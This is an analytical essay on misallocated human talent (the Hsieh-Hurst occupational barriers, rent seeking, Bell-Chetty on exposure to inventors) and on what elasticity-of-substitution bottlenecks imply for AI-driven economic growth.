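# What misallocated human talent reveals about the bottlenecks between intelligence and output

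## What it means to turn intelligence into output

Economists say talent is misallocated when people work where they produce less than they could elsewhere because of barriers, misdirected rewards or a lack of information. Talent is also wasted because many able children never get the training that would make their ability useful, and many trained adults lack the equipment, colleagues or institutions they would need to do much with their training. Economists first studied these problems to understand growth and fairness among people. People now also use the evidence in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI may make thinking cheap and abundant, and the human record is one of the few sources of evidence on how extra thinking affects output.

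A large share of human talent is wasted. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, estimates from OECD statistics that only one or two people in every thousand worldwide do research. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that American children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families below the median income. The gap persisted among children with similar maths scores. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé compared contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for teenagers, and found that those from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer papers than equally talented contestants from richer ones.

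### Two lessons from the same waste

Some people conclude from this that cognition cannot be the scarce input. They argue that if so much ability sits idle, something else must be limiting output, and AI will run into the same obstacles. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. His example was clean water, which most of sub-Saharan Africa cannot reliably get, though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be hard to notice in any one year but enormous over decades.

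The opposite lesson comes from removing barriers to work. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) attribute between 20 and 40 percent of the growth in US output per person from 1960 to 2010 to a better match between people and occupations, as women and black Americans entered work that had been closed to them. If moving existing talent into better jobs raised output that much, a vast new supply of machine ability ought to raise it far more. Charles Jones names "finding new Einsteins" and AI as the two broad reasons growth might speed up.

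Both arguments depend on words that people use loosely. That problem comes before the separate question of whether a barrier that stopped a person would also stop a machine.

### Scarce, binding, missing, misplaced

Intelligence, or cognition, is the capacity of a person or a machine to solve problems, learn and plan. Economists can count it as an input to production, like steel or electricity. Talent is narrower than intelligence, and means a person's ability at a particular kind of work, whether inborn or developed early. Output is whatever the work produces, such as cars, cured patients or, at the scale of a country, GDP.

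A production function is a formula that gives the output for every combination of inputs. In his lecture slides *Human Capital and Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones writes the production function for new knowledge with four inputs: human capital, physical capital, institutions and the existing stock of ideas. (Charles Jones, whose work also matters to this subject, is a different economist.) The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged.

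A complementary input is anything that, when increased, makes cognition more productive, such as equipment, data, training, colleagues, customers or legal permission. A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the others raises output little. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, illustrate both with schools. AI could write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a functioning classroom, and past some point better materials stop helping. To describe the general case, they borrow the idea of an effector from robotics, meaning a physical thing that changes the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes the effector less wasteful, but a cleverer operator adds nothing once the shovel is digging as well as it can.

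"Cognition is scarce" and "cognition is the binding constraint" are different claims. An input is scarce if people would use more of it if it were cheaper. It is the binding constraint if adding it alone raises output a lot, while adding the other inputs alone does not. Suppose a hospital has three surgeons and one operating theatre. Surgeons are scarce, and the hospital pays them accordingly, but a fourth surgeon would add hardly any operations because the theatre is the binding constraint.

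Working laboratories can be short of ability even when much of it goes unused in the population. A girl with excellent maths scores who never meets an inventor, and never thinks of becoming one, adds nothing to the supply of engineers at a chip laboratory, though the laboratory may badly need what she could have offered. Anyone who argues from idle talent that AI will change little therefore also needs evidence that cognition adds little in the places where people use it.

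The argument from freed talent has a matching gap, which appears when we compare a missing input with a misplaced one. Charles Jones (2023) recounts in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but her only private-sector job offer was as a legal secretary. Hsieh and colleagues report that 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960, compared with 62 percent in 2010. O'Connor had the talent, and the university had trained it. Law firms already had the offices, clients and colleagues that would have made it productive, so they only needed to hire her.

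Gains of this sort measure what talent is worth when it moves to a place that already has the complementary inputs, not what the thousandth extra lawyer would add to the same office. They also run out. As Charles Jones points out, once everyone in an economy is in the right job, moving people around can't produce any more growth.

The comparison understates AI's potential in one respect, though. An AI system can be copied to do new work while the original continues its own, whereas a person who changes jobs leaves the old one. Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the rate of white men from high-income families. They caution that this need not make the country better off overall, because the new inventors might have left other careers with large benefits to society.

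### The formula

Patel put the case against Cowen as a question: if a company had a thousand times more of its best people, would bottlenecks really eat all of it? The standard way to answer uses a production function with two inputs:

Y = [a I^r + (1 − a) K^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, I is cognition, and K is the other input that cognition works with, such as equipment, energy or laboratory time. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much cognition matters at the start, and r sets how well one input can substitute for the other. Economists usually convert r to the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If cognition becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other input, a firm minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of cognition to the other input by a percentage equal to the elasticity, which means half a percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and 2 percent if it is 2. The elasticity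 is the same however much of each input there is, so the formula is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES.

The formula is a family of averages, as Benjamin Jones's slides explain. When r is 1, it is the ordinary weighted average, and either input can replace the other entirely. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric average, with an elasticity of 1. When r is −1, it is the harmonic average, which leans towards the smaller number. As r falls without limit, output approaches the smaller of the two inputs.

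Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so output also starts at 1. Cognition then rises to 1,000 while the other input stays at 1.

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. Cognition's term in the bracket shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0005, the other input's term stays at 0.5, and output is 1/0.5005, or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, the bracket is about 16.3, and output is its square, or about 266. After the same thousandfold increase in cognition, output is therefore more than a hundred times as high at an elasticity of 2 as at 0.5.

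| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognition | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

With an elasticity below one, output has a ceiling, and most of the gain arrives early. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase in cognition raises output from 1 to 1.8, and all further increases add at most about 0.2. The marginal products of cognition and the other input both start at 0.5. After a thousandfold increase in cognition, its marginal product has fallen to about two millionths, while that of the other input has risen to about 2. Cowen made the same point to Patel when he said that more intelligence makes every other constraint bind harder.

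The ceiling also depends on the input's weight, a. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − a), so an unlimited supply of an input doubles output if its weight is half, and raises output by about 2 percent if its weight is 2 percent. Software also makes up roughly 2 percent of the US economy, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist that summarises a recent article by Charles Jones. The post also reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. With equal weights and unlimited cognition, the two-input formula gives a gain that small only at an elasticity of about 0.2, a far tighter bottleneck than any in the table.

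### Which elasticity?

So the dispute over AI and growth is largely about one number that nobody has measured directly, the elasticity of substitution between the physical and intelligence sides of the economy. Kording and Marinescu say as much. They set it at 0.6, the middle of the range other researchers found for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligent one. That is a sensible stopgap, but the trade-off between workers and machines in a factory is weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times today's cognition.

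Benjamin Jones used 24 million journal articles and 3.9 million patents to estimate how the abilities of research teammates combine. He found that they combine in a way that falls between a geometric and a harmonic average, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 1. As in a string quartet, a weak member brings down the whole team's work, and a stronger teammate can't fully compensate. This supports the idea that weak parts drag down research, but the estimate covers only how people combine with other people, not how well thinking can replace experiments or equipment.

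Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for necessary tasks done so badly or slowly that they limit the result of the whole process. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, this means that the elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one. A person at a desk today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) attributes this to the fact that somebody must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which he expects to take time.

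People can also talk past each other because they have different elasticities in mind. Kording and Marinescu assume an elasticity of 2.2 between AI and human labour on intelligence tasks, and 0.6 between intelligence and physical inputs such as laboratories. Someone thinking of the first number may expect explosive growth, while someone thinking of the second will expect a plateau. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* that growth could rise very substantially if AI is a suitable substitute for human labour. If that includes physical as well as mental work, much of the physical side is no longer a fixed input.

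### How fast the other input can grow

The worked example held the other input fixed, but in any real economy it changes. With cognition still at 1,000 and the elasticity at 0.5, doubling the other input raises output from 2 to 4, and increasing it tenfold raises output to about 20. When cognition is plentiful and hard to substitute for the other input, output grows almost in proportion to that input. At an elasticity of 2, doubling the other input raises output only from 266 to 273.

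If past trends continue, AI and physical capital would grow at very different speeds. In one scenario that Kording and Marinescu simulate, the stock of AI doubles every six months, which means a thousandfold increase in five years. US capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that adds up to 18 percent over five years. Robots could narrow the gap, since they turn physical labour into something that factories can produce, but the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, and the decline is slowing.

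Past performance may be a poor guide here, because the bottleneck changes the incentives. In the example, the marginal product of the other input quadruples when cognition becomes abundant, so anyone who can supply more of that input stands to earn a great deal. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects on this ground to the Jones and Tonetti model, in which new ideas raise productivity across all tasks by a common process. Real firms, Coey argues, would aim their research at the tasks that limit output. Noah Smith (Noahpinion, 2026) adds that data centres and robots are both physical capital, so a society can build more of either by reinvesting part of its output. In models where output is reinvested in machines and ideas that raise output further, growth can accelerate even with an elasticity below one.

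Money buys some complementary inputs much faster than others. It can buy robots and power stations, if slowly, but as Conversable Economist notes, it cannot buy more land. Cowen's list, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), includes energy, data, regulation and sluggish institutions, and the last two depend on people agreeing to change how they do things. Cowen's example for Patel was a drug that would once have taken twenty years to develop and now takes ten, but must still go through the same system of clinical trials at the end.

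## Talent in the wrong jobs and what it costs

Suppose a clinic needs one surgeon and one clerk, and has two people, A and B, to fill the jobs. A would produce 10 units of output as a surgeon and 4 as a clerk, while B would produce 6 as a surgeon and 5 as a clerk. With A as the surgeon and B as the clerk, they produce 15 in total. If a rule then bars A from surgery, they have to swap jobs, and their total output falls by a third, to 10, even though both are as able as before.

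The loss depends on who takes the job instead. If B could produce 9 as a surgeon, the clinic would lose only 2 from the swap. Keeping people out of a job lowers output a lot when people's relative strengths differ widely, but only slightly when the replacement is nearly as good.

The reason A isn't operating doesn't affect output. The clinic may refuse to hire A, a medical school may have refused to train A, or A may have grown up where people like A didn't become surgeons and may now prefer the desk. Discrimination lowers the clinic's output only when it changes who does what, so unequal pay alone may not lower it. Suppose everyone earns what they produce, except that the clinic withholds half of A's pay as a surgeon. A still earns 5 in surgery, compared with 4 at the desk, so A stays in surgery and the clinic still produces 15. If the clinic withholds 70 percent, A earns only 3 in surgery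 and moves to the desk, and output falls to 10.

### Sixty-seven occupations

The economist A. D. Roy set out a general model of job choice in 1951, in which each person has some level of skill in every occupation and takes the job that pays them best. Economists have found the Roy model hard to test because, as *Sharp bounds and testability of a Roy model of STEM major choices* (2017) notes, people select themselves into jobs. Earnings statistics therefore don't show what a surgeon would have earned as a clerk.

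In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) added barriers to Roy's model and fitted it to American census data from 1960 to 2010. They sorted people aged 25 to 54 into four groups (white men, white women, black men and black women) and 66 paid occupations plus work at home. According to an early draft of the paper, 18 percent of white men worked in high-skilled occupations such as management, engineering, medicine and law in 1960, compared with 2 percent of women and black workers.

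The model has a wedge for each kind of barrier. Discrimination at work acts like a tax, d, on what a person earns in an occupation. Barriers to training act like a surcharge, t, on the cost of acquiring the skills for it. Hsieh and colleagues set both to zero for white men, so they measure everyone else's barriers relative to theirs. The two wedges combine into one number, which divides the reward from entering the occupation:

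barrier = (1 + t)^0.103 / (1 − d)

The exponent means that 1 percent more spending on education raises a person's skill by about 0.1 percent. If discrimination takes half of a woman's pay, the barrier is 2. For training alone to create the same barrier, its cost would have to rise more than 800-fold. No college charged women that much more, so the surcharge can't be a literal price. Hsieh and colleagues intend it to cover every difference in childhood and schooling that kept a group from acquiring skills, including admission rules, underfunded schools, and parents and teachers who favoured boys. Women could not have overcome many of these obstacles by paying more.

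Groups can also differ in their preferences. Women in 1960 may have liked some occupations less on average, or followed social norms against entering them. These preferences can change over time in the model.

Finally, each person draws a talent for every occupation at random from a Fréchet distribution, which has a long upper tail, so most people are middling at any given job and a few are outstanding. A higher value of the parameter θ means that people differ less in talent. The distribution is used partly for convenience, because it gives a short formula for who goes where. The share of a group entering an occupation is proportional to the occupation's reward, after accounting for the barrier, raised to the power θ.

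Hsieh and colleagues use a θ of 2. If two occupations are equally attractive, half of a group enters each. A barrier of 2 on one of them cuts its weight to a quarter, so only a fifth of the group enters it. A barrier of 10 cuts the share to about 1 percent. They infer a barrier of roughly 10 for white women in law and medicine in 1960, falling below 2 by 2010. If discrimination at work had been the only cause, women lawyers in 1960 would have earned about a tenth of what they produced. That is hard to believe, which suggests that much of the barrier came from something other than discrimination at work.

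A barrier lowers what women earn in an occupation, but it also keeps out all but exceptionally able women, whose ability raises the average. Because the model uses a Fréchet curve for talent, the two effects cancel exactly, and the pay gap in an occupation can't be used to measure the barrier to entering it. Hsieh and colleagues therefore infer barriers mainly from headcounts. In 1980 young white women were 64 times as likely as young white men to work as secretaries and a quarter as likely to work as lawyers, yet the pay gap was nearly the same in both jobs.

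Job preferences affect pay. If women had simply disliked law, firms would have had to pay them extra to attract them, and the gap between men's and women's pay would have been smaller there. The gap was no smaller in skilled occupations, so Hsieh and colleagues attribute most of women's underrepresentation in them to barriers.

### Cohorts and calendar years

Hsieh and colleagues use timing to separate the effects of barriers to training from those of discrimination at work. A barrier to training harms people before their careers begin, and the effect lasts for the rest of their working lives. Discrimination at work in a given year affects everyone who has a job that year, whatever their age.

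They follow each cohort, meaning people born in the same decade or so, from ages 25–34 to ages 45–54, and compare its pay with white men's. When discrimination weakens, the pay gap narrows partway through people's careers. When only training barriers weaken, the next cohort starts with a smaller gap, but older workers see no improvement. For white women, the starting gap shrank much more from one cohort to the next than its path over a career changed, which points to weaker training barriers. For Black men, the gap narrowed both between cohorts and during careers, especially between the 1960s and the 1980s.

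This method shows how the two barriers changed but not how large each was to begin with, so Hsieh and colleagues assume that each made up half of the combined barrier in 1960.

### How much growth

To estimate how much falling barriers contributed to growth, Hsieh and colleagues simulate the economy with every barrier held at its 1960 level, while technology, preferences, the returns to schooling and the size of each group change as before. In the main version, the difference between this economy and the actual one, which is due to falling barriers, is 41.5 percent of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Lower training barriers alone would have produced 36 percent of the growth, and weaker discrimination alone about 8 percent.

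White women contributed by far the most, largely because there are so many of them. White men's pay ended up about 11 percent lower than it would have been otherwise, because new competition pushed some of them into worse-paid work. Removing all the barriers that remained in 2010 would produce a one-time GDP increase of 9.9 percent.

Part of the 41.5 percent comes from people entering paid work. GDP leaves out housework and childcare at home, so when somebody leaves home for a job, measured output rises by the full value of the job, with nothing subtracted for the work they no longer do at home. The share of people in paid work rose from 60 to 76 percent, and falling barriers explain about nine-tenths of that rise. Including an estimate of home output lowers the contribution of falling barriers to growth from 41.5 to 32.7 percent. Their contribution to growth in output *per worker* is 24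 percent. Weaker discrimination alone would have lowered output per worker by drawing in people with only marginal talent for the jobs they took.

This also explains part of the gap between these figures and older ones. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2013), in a draft under the same title, put the contribution at 15 to 20 percent. The draft included home output from the start. It also treated each decade separately, so it could not follow cohorts or distinguish barriers in training from barriers at work. It estimated 20.4 percent if every barrier was in training and 15.9 percent if every barrier was at work. Leaving out the home raised these to 24.9 and 21.8 percent. The draft also assumed that talent varies less between people, with a θ of about 4.6. In the 2019 version, moving θ from 2 to 4 lowers the main result to 32.2 percent. With home output included in both versions, the estimated contribution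 to total output rose from 16–20 percent to about 33 percent as the model changed.

The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution between occupations, such as medicine and management. Hsieh and colleagues set it at 3 but admit that they have no information about it. With an elasticity close to 1, changes in the barriers explain only 22.2 percent of growth in market output, although the share they explain of growth in total output barely moves. A rough version of the calculation, which assumes that the logarithms of the barriers are normally distributed, attributes only about 12 percent of growth in total output to these changes. Hsieh and colleagues reject that assumption, but the gap between 12 and 33 percent shows how much the result depends on the distribution of the barriers. It is also uncertain how much the result depends on the assumed distribution of talent. Ansari, Donaldson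 and Wiles (2024) point out that trade models often use the same Fréchet distribution, and that economists do not know how sensitive the results of those models are to it.

### Was it really talent?

Everything so far assumes that women's talents relative to men's, and black workers' relative to white workers', did not change between 1960 and 2010. Hsieh and colleagues write that "we cannot proceed without it". The assumption allows the groups to differ in talent as long as the differences stay the same. In an extreme case they test, where every difference between groups that remained in 2010 reflects talent and not barriers, falling barriers still explain 36 percent of growth. Assuming that women never faced barriers in physically demanding jobs such as construction and firefighting lowers the main estimate only to 38.7 percent, because most of the gain came from women becoming lawyers,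 doctors, scientists, professors and managers. The assumption also fits scores on the US military's aptitude test, where working women did about as well as working men in both 1979 and 1997.

A technology that changed women's prospects without removing a barrier is a harder case. Better contraception let women plan long periods of training and work, which made a medical degree a better investment. In the 2013 draft, Hsieh and colleagues consider whether such changes drove the whole shift. If they did, the gains in pay would be about the same size, but women's choices in 1960 might have been efficient under the conditions of the time, so the growth would not be evidence of wasted talent.

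The most revealing test assumes that every worker would be equally good at every job and that people choose occupations purely by taste. Falling barriers and changing group preferences then explain 19.8 percent of growth, which is the lower end of the published range of 20 to 40 percent. In their introduction, Hsieh and colleagues credit that fifth of growth to falling barriers, but in their table, barriers alone explain only 5.6 percent, and the rest requires changes in preferences as well. They don't believe this version, because changes in pay and employment across occupations suggest that about 22 percent of people sort by taste and the rest by ability. With that mix, the explained share of growth is 37.4 percent.

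The pure-taste version still matters for judging what ability is worth. It assumes that nobody has an unused talent for a particular job, such as surgery, yet it attributes a fifth of growth to people moving into occupations where anybody's work produced more. In the main version such talent exists, but the gains also depend on training and access, and Hsieh and colleagues cannot measure the contribution of talent separately. Their larger figure for training, 36 percent against 8, if anything suggests that training and access were scarce. The results are therefore weak support for the claim that a large supply of machine ability would have a similar effect without that support.

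### Outside the United States

Economists have since applied the approach to poorer countries, where the barriers are often higher. Lee (2024), in *Allocation of Female Talent and Cross-Country Productivity Differences*, studied 66 countries and found that women in low-income countries face greater barriers outside farming. Women with a talent for office or factory work therefore end up on farms, where they are less productive. In a 2022 draft, Lee calculated that lowering the barriers to American levels would raise output per farm worker by 16.6 percent, because the people who left farming would be those least suited to it.

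The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported another cross-country comparison, which estimates that removing barriers to women's work would raise output by 15 to 20 percent in many countries. The gain would be about 24 percent in Egypt but only 5 percent in Peru, which has a similar income level. In India, the barriers hardly changed between 1990 and 2022 despite rapid growth. The research network IGC estimates that Indian states lose roughly 5 to 15 percent of their output to such distortions, with the largest losses in the poorest states. These are all model-based estimates of what would happen if barriers disappeared, whereas the American study at least explains growth that took place.

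Caste is a harder case for the theory. For men from India's most disadvantaged castes and tribes, *Talent Allocation in India* attributes all of the improvement in allocation between 1983 and 2012 to their catching up in education, which fits the American finding about training. But a study summarised in Ideas for India found that the link between a caste and its traditional occupation also does some good, because people in the same trade help each other through caste networks and parents pass on what they know. Removing these links in the study's model moves workers to jobs that suit them better, but total output rises only a little, and in some versions falls, because the workers lose that help and knowledge.

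### Well paid and unproductive

Even when no barrier keeps them out of productive work, able people may choose unproductive work because it pays better. The private return to a job is what the worker earns from it, and the social return is what everyone gains. When the two differ, the economy can waste talent even if everyone takes the best-paid job open to them. Rent seeking is economists' term for work that earns money mainly by capturing existing wealth, such as lobbying for a monopoly or collecting bribes.

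Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued from historical examples that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people do. Romans could get rich from land, moneylending or politics without losing standing, but not from industry or commerce. Cicero governed the province of Cilicia honestly and still came home with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he considered a luxurious annual income. In imperial China, the surest way to wealth and rank was an examination heavy on Confucian philosophy and calligraphy, which only a few hundred people passed every three years during the Song dynasty. Medieval barons fought for land and developed better castles and cavalry tactics in the process. Cistercian monks were by then spreading water mills across Europe, with tax exemptions that let them keep more of the proceeds.

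Baumol was especially interested in inventions that Rome had but hardly used, and that spread quickly in the later Middle Ages. If he is right, the Romans had enough ingenuity but lacked a reason to apply it. But he chose his cases himself, relied on historians' accounts, and said that none of his evidence was conclusive. Too many other things changed between the two periods to be sure what made the difference.

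Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, independently reached the same idea and built a growth model around it. In their model, a person's ability is the factor by which they can improve the technology of a firm they run. Workers' earnings rise in proportion to their ability, but entrepreneurs' earnings rise more than proportionally because a better technique is worth more in a larger firm. The most able people therefore start firms. Everyone copies the best technique a period later, so the ability of the best entrepreneur sets the growth rate. If that person can improve technology by 3 percent, the economy grows by 3 percent per period.

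Rent seeking can offer the same kind of oversized reward to ability. If it attracts everyone who could have improved technology by more than 1 percent, growth falls to 1 percent, even if those people are a tiny part of the workforce. Whether exclusion wastes talent depends on which jobs people are excluded from. Murphy and colleagues point out that, under the model, if a dominant group shuts a minority out of the army and the bureaucracy, the minority's ablest members may start firms instead, and growth may rise.

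To test the theory, Murphy and colleagues used the share of each country's college students in engineering as a rough stand-in for talent going into entrepreneurship, and the share in law for talent going into rent seeking. They compared these shares in 1970 with growth in income per person from 1970 to 1985, first in 91 countries and then in the 55 that had at least 10,000 college students. The figures below give the change in annual growth, in percentage points, that goes with an extra 10 percent of students in each subject, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from zero.

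| Countries | Held constant | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Income in 1960 | +0.54 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.25) |
| 91 | Also investment, schooling, government spending, coups | −0.10 (0.23) | −0.24 (0.20) |
| 55 | Income in 1960 | +1.25 (0.37) | −0.65 (0.49) |
| 55 | Also investment, schooling, government spending, coups | +0.54 (0.34) | −0.78 (0.40) |

From this, Murphy and colleagues conclude that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth." Their evidence is much weaker than this claim. In the full sample, the benefit of engineers disappears once the comparison controls for investment, schooling, government spending and coups. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to primary school, and a country that is building factories will attract students to engineering. The result for lawyers approaches statistical significance only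 in the smaller sample. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers do different jobs in different countries, and that they don't know what ultimately causes these relationships. The data also show how many students chose engineering, but not whether the best students did.

The theory nevertheless raises a problem for the American growth estimates. Hsieh and colleagues value a woman's move from secretary to lawyer by what the market pays for the work, and law is one of the occupations behind their result. Murphy and colleagues use law as their main example of wasted talent. If part of a lawyer's income comes at the expense of the opposing client, some of the measured gain is a transfer. This doubt hardly applies to the women who became doctors and scientists, and even Murphy and colleagues say that few activities are pure rent seeking. But their regressions are too weak to estimate how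 much of the gain to subtract.

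## People who could have become inventors and did not

A twelve-year-old who has never met an inventor may never consider becoming one, however well it would pay. Models of job choice such as Roy's do not account for this, because they assume that people consider every occupation. By contrast, a woman who faced barriers to a legal career in 1960 still knew that the career existed and could weigh it against teaching or typing.

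Exposure to innovation means contact with inventors during childhood, through family or neighbourhood. Bell and colleagues use the term "lost Einsteins" for people who would have made important inventions if they had had this exposure. Children can also fail to become inventors because they lack the ability, their families can't pay for the training, or schools and employers turn them away. A child who lacks only exposure could do the work, afford the training and get the job, but never tries to become an inventor.

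How much invention a country loses depends partly on why potential inventors never became inventors. Barriers mostly keep out people who would have been middling inventors, because brilliant ones have enough to gain that they will overcome the barriers. Lack of exposure to invention can keep out both groups.

### Patents, tax returns and test scores

Bell and colleagues searched federal tax records by name, city and state for the inventors named on American patents and patent applications between 1996 and 2014, and found 88 percent of them, or 1.2 million people. They counted anyone named as an inventor, including employees whose company owns the patent. To trace people back to childhood, they used the tax returns on which parents had claimed them as dependants. The resulting sample had 16.4 million people born between 1980 and 1984, of whom about two in every thousand had become inventors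 by 2014.

Bell and colleagues found that 8.3 in every thousand children from the richest 1 percent of families became inventors, compared with 0.84 in every thousand from families below the median income. This tenfold gap comes from people who could have become inventors and did not.

Money for training can't fully explain the gap between rich and poor, because the share of children who become inventors keeps rising among families who are already comfortable. It is 22 percent higher at a family income of about $420,000 than at about $193,000. The gap is also smaller among students at the same colleges. At the ten colleges that produce the most inventors per student, which include MIT, 7.1 percent of students from the richest 1 percent of families became inventors, compared with 4.0 percent of those from below-median families. So most of the gap opens up before people start work, though poorer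 students who reach these colleges are an unusual group.

Differences in ability are harder to rule out as an explanation for why richer children are more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues had maths scores for about 430,000 children from New York City's public schools, 452 of whom became inventors. The rate was 1.93 per thousand among children from the richest fifth of these families and 0.52 among the poorer children who made up the rest. Bell and colleagues then gave more weight to high scorers among the poorer children, so that both groups had the same distribution of third-grade scores (at about age eight). This raised the poorer children's rate to 0.96, closing 31 percent of the gap. Among children with scores in the top 5 percent, the richer ones were still more than twice as likely to become inventors.

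By eighth grade, maths scores account for 48 percent of the gap. Poorer children may start out nearly level and fall behind because of their schools and surroundings, or later tests may simply be better at picking up an ability that was there all along. Bell and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but admit that the scores can't settle it. A third-grader has also had eight years of upbringing already, so even the early scores don't measure inborn ability. (Researchers in Finland have been able to use IQ scores, which the American records lack.)

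In third grade, girls and boys have almost the same spread of maths scores, and the small difference explains only 2.4 percent of the gap between them in invention. The difference in eighth-grade scores explains only 8.5 percent. Yet women make up just 18 percent of inventors born in 1980, up from 7 percent of those born in 1940. At that pace, equality would take another 118 years.

### Amplifiers and antennas

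Children whose fathers are inventors are nine times as likely as other children to become inventors (18 per thousand against 2). This might reflect inherited ability or exposure to invention. To separate the two, Bell and colleagues used the 445 technology classes for patents, which are narrow enough to separate synthetic from natural resins. They ranked pairs of classes by closeness, based on how often the same people invent in both.

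Excluding patents shared with their fathers, nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in exactly their father's patent class, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the class closest to it. An inherited gift for electronics could explain why an amplifier inventor's daughter goes into electronics, but it would hardly explain why she works on amplifiers rather than antennas.

The same pattern appears with people outside the family. Children who grow up to be inventors tend to patent in the same technology classes as people in their father's industry and adults near their childhood home. In both cases the link is 85 percent weaker for the next closest classes. Among adults in Boston, people raised in Silicon Valley patent disproportionately in computing, and people raised in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, in medical devices. The pattern holds among people who live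 in the same place in adulthood, so the local supply of jobs can't explain it.

Girls are more likely to grow up to invent in a field if more women near their childhood home invented in it, while the number of men who did so makes no measurable difference. Bell and colleagues calculate that if girls had as much exposure to female inventors as boys have to male ones, women's rate of invention would rise by 164 percent and the gap between the sexes would shrink by 55 percent. They warn that this extrapolates well beyond their data, since no American region has nearly that many female inventors.

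An inherited interest is as unlikely to be this narrow as an inherited talent. But the match between classes only shows that exposure affects *what* people invent. With different neighbours, a gifted child might still have invented something other than an amplifier.

To test whether exposure also affects how many people invent, Bell and colleagues studied families that moved once while a child was growing up. Children who moved to an inventive area at age five were more likely to become inventors than those who moved there at fifteen, as expected if the place matters. The estimates imply that growing up in an area like Austin, at the 75th percentile for inventors per person, instead of one like New Orleans, at the 25th, raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent. By these estimates, about three-quarters of the correlation between an area's patent rate and the share of its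 children who later invent is an effect of the place.

In their 2017 draft, Bell and colleagues put the effect of the same move at 17 to 50 percent, a range they later replaced with 37 percent. The lower figure counted only the influence of neighbours within the same narrow class, and the upper one is roughly the effect if the whole correlation is causal. Because so few people become inventors, a 37 percent increase means only about one extra inventor for every 2,200 children who move.

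The estimate assumes that families who move to inventive areas early don't differ in other relevant ways from those who move there late, but parents who spot a gifted child might move sooner. Comparing siblings would reduce this problem considerably. Bell and colleagues got similar results when they did so, but had too few inventors to rule out chance. They rely instead on earlier research that supports the method for children's later earnings. Adjusting for how rich each area is made little difference. Given how specific the class results are, I would be surprised if exposure had no effect on the number of inventors, but I am much less sure how large the effect is.

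### Would the missing inventors have been any good?

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, put barriers and exposure into one model. Exposure works like a switch. A share λ of people have it on, and compare an inventor's expected reward with a fixed wage elsewhere. Everyone else never invents, whatever the reward. A barrier (or a tax) removes a share τ of an inventor's reward. If people know their own ability when they choose a career, then:

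number of inventors is proportional to λ × (1 − τ)^1.26

total value of inventions is proportional to λ × (1 − τ)^0.26

The 1.26 comes from the distribution of inventors' incomes, in which the best-paid 1 percent earn 22 percent of the total. Both formulas rise in proportion to λ, but the value of inventions barely changes with τ, because a barrier deters the people whose inventions would be worth the least.

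Suppose that two groups have the same abilities, but something cuts the number of inventors in one of them to a quarter. A barrier would have to take two-thirds of the reward to do this. The results then look very different depending on the cause:

| Cause | Inventors | Average value per inventor | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Barrier | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Lack of exposure | 25 | 1 | 25 |

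Bell and colleagues found that inventors who are women, black or Hispanic, or from poorer families earn no more than other inventors and are no more likely to have a patent among the most cited 5 percent. If barriers were the reason these groups have so few inventors, those few should be much better than the rest. Instead, the groups are as scarce among highly cited inventors as among inventors in general, which fits the bottom row of the table.

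The test assumes that the groups have equal ability. This assumption is plausible for girls, given their maths scores, but less safe for poorer children, who already scored 0.65 standard deviations lower than richer ones in third grade. If poorer children had less ability on average by the time they chose careers, a barrier could keep out the weaker ones, and those who became inventors might still be no better than other inventors.

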